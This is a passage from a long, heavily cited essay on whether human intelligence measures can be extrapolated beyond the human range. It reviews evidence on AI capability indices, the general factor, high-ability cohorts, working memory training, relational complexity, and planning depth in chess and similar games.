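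In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested whether the levels are the same distance apart. They took questions from school and reasoning tests that people had already answered, and asked AI models to estimate how the whole world's population would have done. If the scales worked as intended, going up one level would always divide the number of people who succeed by ten. The estimated factor was about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 7 for metacognition and 5 for knowledge. For comprehension, the number hardly changed. Going up four levels would then divide the number of people who succeed by about a million for volume, but only by about 700 for knowledge.

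These figures are rough. To check the method, Romero and colleagues had the AI models predict a known result for a whole group from the result for part of it. The predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning tests, but by 12 to 16 on international school tests in maths and science. There were also few very hard questions. Even so, the estimates differ so much that we can't assume "two levels above the best human" means the same for memory as for understanding.

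The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each AI system a single score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes it using the method of Ho and colleagues, who fitted one capability score for each of 179 models and one difficulty score for each of 38 tests. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set two well-known models at 130 and 150 and scaled the rest to match, and it warns that scores are meaningful only in comparison with one another. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but equal gains in the index need not bring equal gains in the things people care about.

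Others have since put people on this scale. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds the scores of people with different levels of expertise on the same tests, to give readers a familiar comparison for the models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also includes people, though it calls putting them on one axis with AI "arguably quite objectionable". A human expert and a machine with the same overall score may answer quite different questions correctly.

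### Is there one direction to extend?

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his site The Technium, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, a parrot, an octopus and a squirrel, but there is no accepted way to do it. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people. Kelly thinks machines will likewise surpass us in many particular ways, but no single machine will be better than us at everything, because every design involves trade-offs.

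Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a more careful version of this argument. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many possible goals and environments, so a single score requires someone to decide how much each counts. Suppose a machine scores 9 for memory and 2 for judgement, and a person scores 3 and 7. With equal weights, the machine averages 5.5 and the person 5. If judgement counts double, the person averages 5.7 and the machine 4.3. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no way to choose the weights that isn't arbitrary. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines abilities far beyond ours with mistakes that few people would make.

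Psychologists who study g have a good reply in the case of people. Scores on different tests are correlated, so most reasonable sets of weights rank people in roughly the same order. If people with good memories usually have good judgement too, how a tester weights the two matters much less. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human abilities are largely separate, but researchers have found positive correlations between tests for a century, which is evidence against a strong version of that view.

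But correlations between tests are weaker among more able people, as Spearman suspected in the 1920s. *Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined studies from many decades and found that the average correlation between tests falls by about 0.15 when a group's average IQ is 30 points higher. Two tests that correlate at 0.45 in a group with an average IQ of 100 should therefore correlate at about 0.30 in a group that averages 130. One possible explanation is that a serious weakness, such as poor attention, lowers someone's scores on every test, while people without one can differ in their particular strengths. Tests that are too easy for able people can also lower the correlations, because nearly everyone in the group gets close to full marks.

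The correlations between test scores get weaker as ability rises, so g is a less useful guide to ability above the human range, though extending the trend to an IQ of 190 wouldn't show that the correlations disappear there. Two minds well beyond the human range might differ from each other far more than two ordinary people do, and there might be no answer to which is more intelligent.

AI systems have something like a general factor of their own. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability number, and these numbers accounted for an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on tests with more than 25 results. The exceptions were systematic. Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images, and Google's did the reverse. The 71 percent figure is some evidence against the claim that machine abilities have no common direction.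 But the models in the study resemble one another much more than any of them resembles a person, and developers usually try to make each new model better at everything.

Kelly's objection applies most strongly to claims about an IQ of 1,000, and less to the argument about amplifying particular capacities. The second doctor has a better memory than the first and is otherwise her equal, so we can compare them without deciding how much weight to give each ability. The comparison becomes difficult only if enlarging her memory makes something else worse. Kelly expects that it would, because a thing that does everything cannot do each part as well as a specialist. That is true when resources are fixed, but a new computer can be faster than an old one and also have more memory, because it is made from better parts.

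Kelly also asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit, since nothing else we can measure in the physical world is infinite. By his own account, the squirrel and the calculator are evidence only about particular abilities. They show that we are not at the limit in memory or arithmetic, but a scale for memory can't show whether we are close to it in reasoning.

### Does more ability keep paying at the top?

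If the human range is our best evidence, its upper end should be the most informative part. Popular writers often claim that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120, and that character and luck matter instead. That would count against the third premise, that the relation continues above the highest human levels.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is the best-known evidence against this. Very able twelve- and thirteen-year-olds all get nearly full marks on tests for their age. To avoid this ceiling, the researchers gave them the SAT, an American college admission test written for students several years older, which spread out their scores. The most able 1 percent of people have IQs from about 135 to 195, a range as wide as that from 75 to 135, and a test with too few hard questions gives them all similar scores.

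The figures Sotala quotes imply that, within the top 1 percent, the highest-scoring quarter had 1.9 times the lowest quarter's odds of a doctorate and 2.1 times its odds of a patent. The group selected at one in 10,000 had almost six times the lowest quarter's odds of a patent. Samples in this research are large for such rare people, and one of the main reports, by Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), covered 1,243 boys and 732 girls. In quarters of about 500, patent rates of 7.5 percent in the highest and 3.8 percent in the lowest would mean about 37 and 19 people with patents. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be pure chance.

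Able students may go to better universities, and the universities might be responsible for what they achieve later. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 participants for more than 25 years and partly addressed this by comparing people whose highest degree was at the same level. In each group (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with their maths score at about thirteen. But people with the same level of degree may still have studied at very different universities, and early success on a famous test can itself lead to opportunities.

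In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Brown, Wai and Chabris looked across the whole population for a threshold above which higher scores stop helping. They used four studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain from youth into adult life, and tested whether a straight line or a curve better described the relationship between scores and outcomes such as education, work and health. They found no threshold. In nearly every case the curve was hardly better, and on average it explained only an extra 0.1 percent of the variation.

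This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120, where there were thousands of participants. It is much weaker evidence against a higher threshold, because only about 65 of 48,558 typical people would have IQs above 145, and one or two would be above 160. The straight line also depends on the spacing of the IQ scale, which psychologists chose, and the same results would curve on a scale with different spacing.

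*The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023), a Swedish study, seems to contradict all this. It compared the wages of 59,000 men with their scores on tests taken for military service. Higher earners generally had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

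Brown and colleagues asked how well people of a given ability do, whereas Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able people of a given income are. Suppose 9,000 ordinary men each have a 1 percent chance of getting a very highly paid job, and 1,000 exceptionally able men each have a 5 percent chance. Then 90 ordinary men and 50 exceptional ones will hold those jobs. Most of the men at the top will be ordinary, even though the exceptional men were five times as likely to get there. If luck and family connections then decide which of them earn €100,000 and which earn €300,000, the proportion of exceptional men will be the same at both levels, and average ability will stop rising with income.

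So the plateau shows that very high pay is a poor sign of very high ability, and that something other than ability separates the highest earners from the merely well paid. It does not show that extra ability stops being useful. Income is also a doubtful measure of usefulness, since someone who solves harder problems than anybody else may be working on something that pays little.

### Higher rates and different kinds

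The evidence from the top of the human range supports the third premise up to about the limit of human ability, but it does not support the fourth, that going further amounts to a change of kind. The rise from 3.8 to 7.5 percent means that a larger share of people earned patents, but people in the lowest quarter and people outside the top 1 percent earned them too. A group that simply learned faster, or worked longer because it enjoyed the work, could produce the same difference.

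Counting patents and doctorates would not reveal a qualitative change in ability even if there were one, because a patent for a better bottle top counts the same as one for the transistor. To detect such a change within the human range, researchers would need to find an achievement that people above some level of ability manage and people below it never do, even with more time and good colleagues, and none of these studies looked for one.

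Passing a test that everyone else fails would not by itself show a different kind of ability. Javier Sotomayor is the only man who has cleared 2.45 metres in the high jump, but nobody thinks he jumped in a way other people cannot, and the next best jumpers were only two or three centimetres behind. A fixed bar turns a small difference in degree into a complete difference in results, which is all the threshold reading requires.

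The history of mathematics is more useful for the in-principle reading. Perhaps only a handful of people in the seventeenth century could have invented calculus, but teenagers now learn it at school. The most able people often reach an idea first, sometimes decades before anyone else would have, but other specialists can usually follow once it has been explained. As far as anyone knows, no genius has understood something that nobody else could learn.

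## Whether working memory is what limits reasoning

We cannot learn from studies of very able people which of their abilities matters most, because such people tend to do well on nearly every mental test. Many psychologists suspect it is working memory, which predicts reasoning ability better than any other single ability they have measured. If a small working memory is the main limit on reasoning, the second premise of the extrapolation looks fairly safe. That premise requires that working memory cause good reasoning and that there be some way to increase working memory without changing the rest of the mind.

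### How close is the correlation?

In *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, Kyllonen and Christal (1990) tested four groups of 412 to 723 people. One of the memory tests showed people the equations A = B/2, B = C − 4 and C = 8, and asked for the value of each letter. People had to remember the first two equations until they saw the third, because only then could they start solving them. The reasoning tests included word problems and verbal analogies. Across the four groups, the correlation between working-memory capacity and reasoning ability ranged from 0.80 to 0.90.

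The choice of tests may explain part of this. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, point out that being good at arithmetic would help with both the equations and one of the reasoning problems, which asked how long Pat works on an average day.

Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and found an average correlation of only 0.48 between the two abilities. The square of a correlation is the share of the differences in one ability that goes with differences in the other, which here is about 23 percent. Klaus Oberauer and three colleagues replied that Ackerman's group had used the wrong statistics. They reanalysed the data and got a correlation of 0.85, which raises the share to 72 percent. A third group found a correlation of 0.72 across 14 sets of data, which makes the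 share 52 percent.

The low and high figures can both be right. Ackerman's group averaged correlations between single tests, and a score on any single test depends partly on luck and on skills specific to that test. If the two abilities correlate at 0.85, and each test correlates at 0.75 with the ability it measures, the tests will correlate at 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.48. The higher figure is therefore a better estimate of how closely the abilities themselves are related, though it depends on the statisticians' model of what the tests have in common.

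Even Oberauer's group did not think that working memory and reasoning were the same. People who reason well about words do not always reason as well about numbers, but memory for words is closely correlated with memory for numbers.

### What would a larger memory do?

An engineer could not predict the effect of enlarging a memory from a correlation of 0.85 between working memory and reasoning. Good reasoning might raise memory scores, for instance when people notice that the digits 2, 4, 8, 1, 6 are the powers of two run together. Boredom may lower a participant's scores on both kinds of test. A low mutation load might improve both abilities without either affecting the other.

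Psychologists explain the correlation in several ways, which lead to different predictions about the doctor with forty facts. The simplest explanation is a true limit on storage. Cowan, who put the limit at about four chunks, argues in *The Magical Mystery Four* that people can finish a mental task only if they can hold the information while they work on it. *Enhancing Intelligence*, a 2018 paper on memory training, concludes that people who overcome the limit should reason better, even on tasks unlike a memory test. On this theory, the second doctor should keep gaining as long as her cases have more relevant parts than she can hold.

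Other psychologists think control of attention is what matters. Repeating digits backwards is almost twice as closely related to intelligence as repeating them forwards, although both require storing the same digits. *Working memory, short-term memory, and general fluid intelligence* reports that working memory is strongly connected to fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on knowledge, but that short-term storage alone is not. It attributes this to differences in how well people keep a thought active despite distraction. Unsworth and Engle's hypothesis about filtering out irrelevant information is similar. On this view, extra storage might even give the doctor more to be distracted by. Better attention would help her, but if distraction causes a tenth of her mistakes, even perfect attention can prevent only that tenth.

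Oberauer, Süß and colleagues doubt both accounts in *Which working memory functions predict intelligence?* (2008). They found that people's ability to combine separate items into a relation predicted their reasoning at least as well as their ability to store and process items did. This fits Oberauer's experiments with word lists, and it means an engineer would need to increase the number of links a mind can hold at once.

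The psychologists Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway think that most mental tests draw on an overlapping set of processes, and that weakness in any one of them can make a person fail. Suppose a puzzle requires someone to keep the goal in mind, spot a pattern and mentally rotate a shape. If she does each of these correctly 80 percent of the time, she solves 51 percent of such puzzles. Even if she never lost track of the goal, she would solve only 64 percent. Making each process 95 percent reliable would raise this to 86 percent. On this theory, improving one capacity soon stops helping, and an engineer would do better to improve them all.

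The last explanation is that abilities strengthen one another as a child grows. A child who remembers more of what she hears learns more words, and the words help her remember. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2006 and showed that the process could produce the correlations between tests even if the abilities were unconnected at birth. Suppose memory and reasoning each end up at 60 points plus 0.4 times the level of the other, so that both settle at 100. Raising memory's starting figure from 60 to 70 would bring memory to about 112 and reasoning to about 105. An adult given the same boost might notice little difference at first, because the gain in reasoning builds up over years of learning.

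Evidence that separates these theories is hard to find. Critics of the storage theory argued that if it were true, memory should matter more as puzzles get harder and have more parts, which often does not happen. *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations* explains why this argument fails. Nearly everyone solves the easiest puzzles and fails the hardest, so success on either can hardly correlate with anything. The correlation with memory is therefore strongest for puzzles of medium difficulty, whichever theory is right.

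### Taking capacity away

Experimenters can test for a causal link by occupying part of someone's working memory. Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 students puzzles from a well-known test of fluid intelligence. Each puzzle is a three-by-three pattern with a piece missing, and the student picks the missing piece from eight options. Some students said a random digit every second, in time with a metronome. Others repeatedly counted to four, pressed four keys in order, or ignored the metronome.

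Only inventing random digits reduced the number of puzzles the students solved. Counting and pressing keys use some storage, but inventing random digits takes constant attention because people easily fall back on familiar sequences. The result suggests that attention limits reasoning more than plain storage does. It is also better evidence than any correlation that working memory contributes to reasoning, because the students whose attention was occupied were chosen at random.

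The distraction accounted for 15 percent of the differences in puzzle scores. When Hagemann and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 more students and working memory tests instead of puzzles, the distraction accounted for 40 percent. If fluid intelligence were just working memory, the two figures should have been similar. Both are imprecise because each condition had about 15 students, but a smaller effect on the puzzles is what we would expect if reasoning also depends on other things.

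This experiment supports the causal half of the second premise, but only for losses of working memory. Reducing working memory can impair reasoning even if increasing it would help little, because something else may then limit reasoning.

### Trying to add capacity

A more direct test is to increase people's working memory and see whether they reason better. Most attempts have used a computer exercise called the dual n-back. A square appears in different positions on a screen while a voice reads out letters, and the player presses a key whenever the position or the letter matches the one from *n* steps earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, the second K is a match. When the player does well, the program increases *n*.

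In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008) had people practise a working memory task for about 25 minutes a day, for 8, 12, 17 or 19 days. They improved more on tests of fluid intelligence than people who did not train, and those who trained for more days improved more. Training accounted for 7 percent of the differences in intelligence scores. The result attracted a lot of attention because psychologists had rarely produced this kind of improvement on tasks unlike the one trained, which is called far transfer.

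But the comparison groups did nothing between the two tests. People who spend weeks on a demanding exercise may expect to improve and try harder on the second test. The trained participants also improved at repeating digits but not at another standard working memory test, which involves reading sentences while remembering words.

Thomas Redick and colleagues (2013) ran a stricter experiment. One group did 20 sessions of the dual n-back, a second did 20 sessions of a visual search exercise that also got harder as they improved, and a third did no training. Both trained groups got much better at their own exercise, but neither improved more than the untrained group on tests of working memory, fluid intelligence or knowledge. On six of the eight tests of fluid intelligence, the n-back group did slightly worse than before.

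*Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* (2013) describes a similar experiment in which the comparison group practised tracking moving objects. Both groups were still better at their own exercise six months later, but again neither improved at anything else.

In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications of this kind. People who trained their working memory improved more than people who did some other activity, by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks almost identical to the training, about 0.3 on other working memory tests, and on average less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic. Adults gained 0.10 on nonverbal reasoning, equivalent to 1.5 IQ points, and those who used the n-back gained 0.15.

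Even these small gains are doubtful. *Working memory training in healthy young adults* (2017), which also found no benefit, examines the studies that reported them. The five largest effects came from groups of fewer than 20 people. In four of the five, the comparison group got worse by more than the trained group got better, and there is no good reason why several weeks of a different activity should make people worse at reasoning. Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) pooled the results of many earlier reviews and estimated far transfer at about zero after allowing for placebo effects and for researchers' tendency to publish only their successes.

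### The student who remembered 79 digits

Training can greatly increase the number of digits a person can repeat from memory. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who could at first repeat seven digits, an ordinary span, when an experimenter read them to him at one per second. After more than 200 hours of practice over about a year and a half, he could repeat 79.

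The student was a keen runner, and he turned groups of three or four digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, nearly a record for the mile. When the digits could not be running times, his span fell almost to where it had started. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six.

His working memory had apparently not grown. Almost all his groups had three or four digits, and he arranged them into larger groups that also had no more than about four members. The same limit still applied at every level, but he had learned to make each item stand for more information.

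By this measure, his memory went further beyond the normal human range than the second doctor's would, since 79 is more than eleven times seven. Yet nobody would expect him to diagnose patients better. A mind may therefore score extremely high on a memory test without having the capacity that the score normally indicates, so anyone who wants to amplify a capacity has to check whether they have raised the capacity itself or only the score.

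### Did the training fail, or did the theory?

The results may be disappointing because working memory capacity doesn't matter much for reasoning. Or capacity may matter, but training never increased it and people only learned tricks for the exercise, as the runner did.

Suppose the gain of 0.3 standard deviations on other working memory tests was a real gain in capacity, and that the correlation of 0.85 exists entirely because memory causes good reasoning. Reasoning should then have improved by about 0.26 standard deviations, or nearly 4 IQ points, which the combined studies should have detected but did not. If instead two-thirds of the memory gain came from tricks that work on similar tests, capacity rose by only 0.1 standard deviations, and reasoning should have improved by about 0.09. That is close to what Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found, so their result is compatible with a strong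 causal link.

Single studies are even less informative. *Working Memory Training for Schoolchildren Improves Working Memory* (Żelechowska, Sarzyńska and Nęcka, 2017) reports that ten training sessions improved the working memory of children aged 8 to 10 but not their intelligence. This is weak evidence that reasoning does not improve with capacity, because the study compared 42 trained children with only 27 others, and an experiment of that size would usually miss a real gain of 0.26 standard deviations.

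*Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?* (2014) raises the same ambiguity and adds that researchers often chose their reasoning tests without a clear idea of why memory training should help with them. Analogies are a better choice because solving them requires comparing one relation with another. The people who trained improved at the memory exercise but not at analogies.

The training studies weaken the claim that people can raise working memory separately from the rest of the mind, at least in healthy people and with a few weeks of practice. They are weaker evidence on whether reasoning would improve if someone did raise it. Hagemann and colleagues find it unsurprising that ten or twelve hours of one exercise did not change such a stable trait. On van der Maas's theory, the benefits of better working memory might also take years to appear. These obstacles need not apply to machines,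 whose memory an engineer can change directly.

### Four variables at once

The number of things a person has to relate in a single step may be a better measure of what reasoning needs than the number of items they have to remember. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) use this measure in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. "Larger than" relates two things, such as an elephant and a mouse. Addition relates three, because in 2 + 3 = 5 any two of the numbers determine the other. A proportion such as 2/3 = 6/9 relates four. Halford thinks most adults can relate four things at once but not five.

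This is hard to test because people simplify problems without noticing. In an account of Halford's research, *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) explains that a baker thinks of "cream the butter, sugar and egg" as one step. Halford therefore needed unfamiliar problems in which every variable mattered at once.

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested people with statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. If an asthma drug helps children more than adults, the interaction involves two variables, the drug and the patient's age. Sex is a third if the gap between children and adults is wider for girls and women than for boys and men. Season is a fourth if this difference between the sexes is greater in summer than in winter, and by this point most readers will have trouble following the example. Whether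 the patient lives in a city could be a fifth.

Thirty academics used to reading this kind of data looked at bar graphs and completed sentences that described them. They did significantly worse and took longer with four variables than with three. With five, they did no better than chance. One said of the four-variable problems, ["everything fell apart and I had to go back"](#).

The remark comes from the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), which also reports Halford's view that people under time pressure may simplify the problem and make the wrong decision.

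This is the best evidence from people for the threshold reading. Adding one variable took competent adults from partial success to guessing, and the academics' difficulty was not a lack of training. A mind that could relate one more variable might therefore often succeed where they could only guess.

The threshold is less sharp than it sounds, because performance had already dropped at four variables before dropping further at five. Each new variable also doubles the number of bars, from 16 with four variables to 32 with five, so some of the difficulty may come from reading so many. Halford's team did not test anyone who could handle five variables, so the benefit of a larger capacity is inferred from the failures of people who lacked it.

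A pencil also removes most of the difficulty. Someone with the heights of all 32 bars can subtract them in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until one number is left. This takes 31 subctractions, but each involves only two numbers, so a person who knows the method needs very little memory, as with the ten random bits.

Halford told the university that we would not be able to understand a world with five dimensions. That would support the in-principle reading, but his experiment tested only what people can relate in their heads, not what they can work out on paper.

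Chunking also helps, but it can hide how variables are related. A driver who thinks of speed as a single thing has to unpack it to see how a change in distance would affect it. Chunking therefore works well when people know which variables belong together. If a doctor has grouped a patient's symptoms by organ and the illness connects one symptom from each organ, she will miss the pattern.

Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible combinations, from 16 with four variables to 32 with five. A mind that could relate forty variables could therefore take in problems with tens of billions of times as many combinations as we can with four. Its power would not necessarily grow in proportion, because that also depends on how many important problems require relating so many variables at once. If most of them break into parts that involve four variables or fewer, the extra capacity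 would mainly save time. Nobody has worked out how many important problems cannot be broken down this way.

### Can a small memory help?

Some researchers have argued that a limited working memory helps learning. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) link this idea to the psychologist Elissa Newport, who was trying to explain why children learn languages better than adults, even though they hold less in memory at once.

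Newport studied deaf people who had used American Sign Language for decades. Those who had learned it from birth mastered its grammar better than those who had started after age 12. The late learners often used complicated signs as fixed wholes. Newport suggested that children discover the parts from which signs are built because they catch only fragments. Suppose a sign has three parts and its meaning has three elements. A learner who takes in everything could match any combination of parts with any combination of elements, which gives 7 × 7, or 49, possible pairings. Noticing only one part and one element at a time reduces the possibilities to 9.

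In 1993, Jeffrey Elman reported something similar in a small neural network trained to predict the next word in a sentence. The network failed when he trained it on complicated sentences from the start, but succeeded when he wiped its memory every three or four words at first and then gradually let it remember more.

Later work has weakened this result. Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated the simulations in 1999 and found that networks learned at least as well when they had the full language and their full memory from the start. They traced Elman's failures to the way he had set up his network before training. Newport's observations about age are better supported than her explanation, because children differ from adults in many ways besides memory, such as how easily their brains change and how much they already know of another language.

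If Newport is right, a child born with an enormous working memory might learn its first language less well, which is another reason to doubt that one capacity can grow without affecting the others. This would be a smaller problem for a machine, because its designers could restrict its memory early in training and enlarge it later, as Elman did.

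## What deeper planning and better self-monitoring would add

Nearly every attempt to enlarge working memory has failed, but people do learn to plan further ahead. Psychologists can therefore track planning depth as it grows in the same person and see how much it helps. Planning and working memory overlap, because imagining a series of moves requires remembering the earlier ones while adding the next.

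### How far ahead do people look?

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game like noughts and crosses. The board has four rows and nine columns, and the first player to get four pieces in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible positions, too many for anyone to memorise, but its rules are simple enough for researchers to model how people play.

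A player's moves do not directly reveal how far ahead she was thinking. To infer this, van Opheusden's team wrote a program that scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row. The program then explores the most promising continuations and ignores moves that score poorly. It also skips some patterns at random, to mimic lapses of attention. The researchers adjusted the program for each player until it tended to choose the same moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play the adjusted program found, counting each side's turn as one move.

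The accuracy of this measure depends on how closely the program resembles the player, and the resemblance seems fairly close. The program predicted 41 percent of moves it had not seen before, far more than picking empty squares at random would. People tended to take longer over positions where the program searched for longer. Observers who watched clips of play could tell the program from people only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

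The program matched people best when it searched four to six moves ahead, which is further than players report planning. People may plan the first few moves firmly and the later ones loosely. A different rule for when the program stops searching gives lower estimates of depth, but depth still rises with expertise.

Thirty people played the game in five sessions. Their planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all, and their Elo ratings rose by 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Slightly worse judgement of positions lowered the ratings by about 7 points, and the rest of the gain is unexplained. A 90-point lead would let the players take 63 percent of the points in a match against their earlier selves, but the 36 points from planning alone would give them only 55 percent. Planning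 depth also grew by almost a move among 1,000 people who played 100 games each on a phone app.

A further experiment gave players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, chosen at random for each game. With more time they planned about half a move deeper, but they did not play better. In the fitted program, they also appeared to overlook more patterns when they had longer, which would have cancelled the benefit. The experiment had only 30 participants, and more time is not the same as more capacity. Still, deeper planning without better results is a direct reason for caution about the second premise of the extrapolation.

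Planning depth may also depend on knowledge. The more experienced players were better at remembering the patterns that matter in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues think this lets them judge each position faster and so examine more positions. Other abilities don't automatically bring depth. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) describes language models as short-sighted planners in the same game.

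### Do chess masters see further or see better?

In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. World-class grandmasters looked no further ahead than strong players, but they chose better moves and were much better at remembering a position after seeing it for a few seconds. Later psychologists concluded that masters mainly recognise familiar patterns and so know what to consider. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that de Groot had compared only five grandmasters with five players who were already very good, so he could easily have missed a difference.

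Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, repeated de Groot's experiment with 48 Swiss players, using one of his positions. The masters looked 5.0 moves ahead on average, and the weakest group, ordinary club players, looked 2.9 ahead. Depth rose by about 0.6 of a move for every 200 Elo points, but it accounted for only about 19 percent of the differences in how good the chosen moves were. The masters examined no more positions than the two groups just below them. They considered fewer candidate first moves, 3.2 on average, against 6.5 for the better of the two club groups. A club player calculated the longest line, which was 23 moves.

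Other results on whether stronger chess players search more are mixed. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) describes a Canadian who improved over nine years from an average tournament player to an international master without a significant increase in search depth. In another experiment, masters examined 52 positions on average before moving, but two even stronger players examined only 23. However, in *Adaptive expert decision making* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2004), which used very complicated positions, stronger players searched much deeper, and the best examined up to ten times as many positions as players in earlier studies.

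The most likely explanation, given in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, is that experts adapt to the position, relying on recognition when it is simple or time is short and calculating when they have to. In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's study with 22 players, including six grandmasters. The strongest players searched faster, but the results otherwise supported his conclusion.

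Researchers disagree about how much search contributes to chess skill, even when they use the same data. When grandmasters had about a sixth of their usual thinking time, their serious mistakes rose from 5.0 to 6.9 per thousand moves. The researchers who counted the mistakes took the increase as evidence that search matters. Gobet and Charness reply that if search were the main source of skill, losing most of the time for it should have caused a far larger increase. Both can be right, because recognition may produce most of a grandmaster's good moves while search prevents a few bad ones.

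A chess master's ability to plan many moves ahead comes partly from knowledge of the game. A beginner who could look five moves ahead would still spend much of that effort on moves a master would never consider.

### The price of one more move

A chess position commonly offers about 35 possible moves, a figure also given in *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (2024). A player examining every possibility would face 1,225 positions after two moves, 1.5 million after four and 53 million after five. Each extra move multiplies the number of positions by 35. A mind that could examine a million times as many positions as another would therefore see just under four moves further, or about two for each side.

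Ignoring bad moves lets a player look much further ahead. According to Gobet and Charness, masters can narrow the choice to three or four plausible moves at each point. With four choices, a player can look ten moves ahead by searching a million positions. Good judgement about what to ignore therefore adds about six moves without any extra searching. It also makes extra capacity more valuable, because a millionfold increase would add ten moves instead of four. But the player may ignore the best move. And even with four choices, a typical game of 76 moves could go in about 6 × 10⁴⁵ ways, so nobody can plan a whole game this way.

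Ordinary players of four-in-a-row also search selectively. The first five moves on its 36 squares can be played in 45 million ways, but *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* calculates that the program fitted to van Opheusden's players searches about five moves ahead by exploring the continuations of only 636 positions.

Looking one more move ahead may reveal that a tempting capture loses the queen, and chess engines have shown that a machine with enough capacity can look much further ahead than people do. But each extra move takes much more computation than the last. Planning depth will therefore usually grow much more slowly than the capacity behind it, and ten times the working memory or speed would not make plans ten times as deep.

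The rules of chess determine exactly what each move does, but real plans also depend on things nobody controls, so they have the same limits as forecasts. *A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) suggests that uncertainty grows exponentially or faster the further ahead one plans, but doesn't test this.

Suppose each stage of a family's move to New York has an 80 percent chance of going as the parents expect. Their plan for the tenth stage will be useful only if the first nine go as expected, which will happen 13 percent of the time. They could also prepare for surprises, but if each stage could turn out in three ways, ten stages would require 59,049 plans. It usually makes more sense to plan a few stages, see what happens and then plan again.

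If the parents were right about each stage 95 percent of the time, the tenth stage of their plan would be useful 63 percent of the time. Looking further ahead is therefore worth more to someone who understands the world better. It is also worth more when early choices are hard to reverse. For example, a family about to sign a five-year lease has good reason to ask which school the children will attend in year four.

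### Knowing which answers to doubt

A good planner must also decide when planning is worth the effort, which is a form of self-monitoring. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) studied this in more than 12 million online games in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*. For each position, they compared the move a chess program preferred after looking one move ahead with the best move it found in a much deeper search. They measured how much a player could gain by thinking as the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves.

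Players thought longer when they had more to gain from it. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when thinking could improve their chances by 40 percentage points than when it would change nothing. Stronger players matched their thinking time to its benefit slightly better. Players also slowed down when the obvious move was the best one but others looked nearly as good. They could not have known in advance whether thinking would help, so they were probably responding to their own uncertainty.

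To measure this kind of insight, psychologists have to separate it from accuracy. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Ben says he is 70 percent sure of every answer. He is well calibrated, because his average confidence exactly matches his results, but his confidence doesn't help him decide which answers to check. Anna is 90 percent sure of her right answers and 60 percent sure of her wrong ones. She is overconfident on average, but she has far more insight than Ben, because she could find all her mistakes by checking the 30 answers she trusts least.

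One simple measure of insight is how often a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Ben would do no better than chance, and Anna would always succeed. But people tend to score higher on this measure when the questions are easier for them. In a 2010 study, Stephen Fleming and colleagues controlled for this by adjusting the difficulty of a visual task until each of 32 people was right about 71 percent of the time. Their insight still differed widely. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau later devised a statistical correction that compares a person's actual accuracy with the accuracy an ideal judge would need to show the same pattern of confidence.

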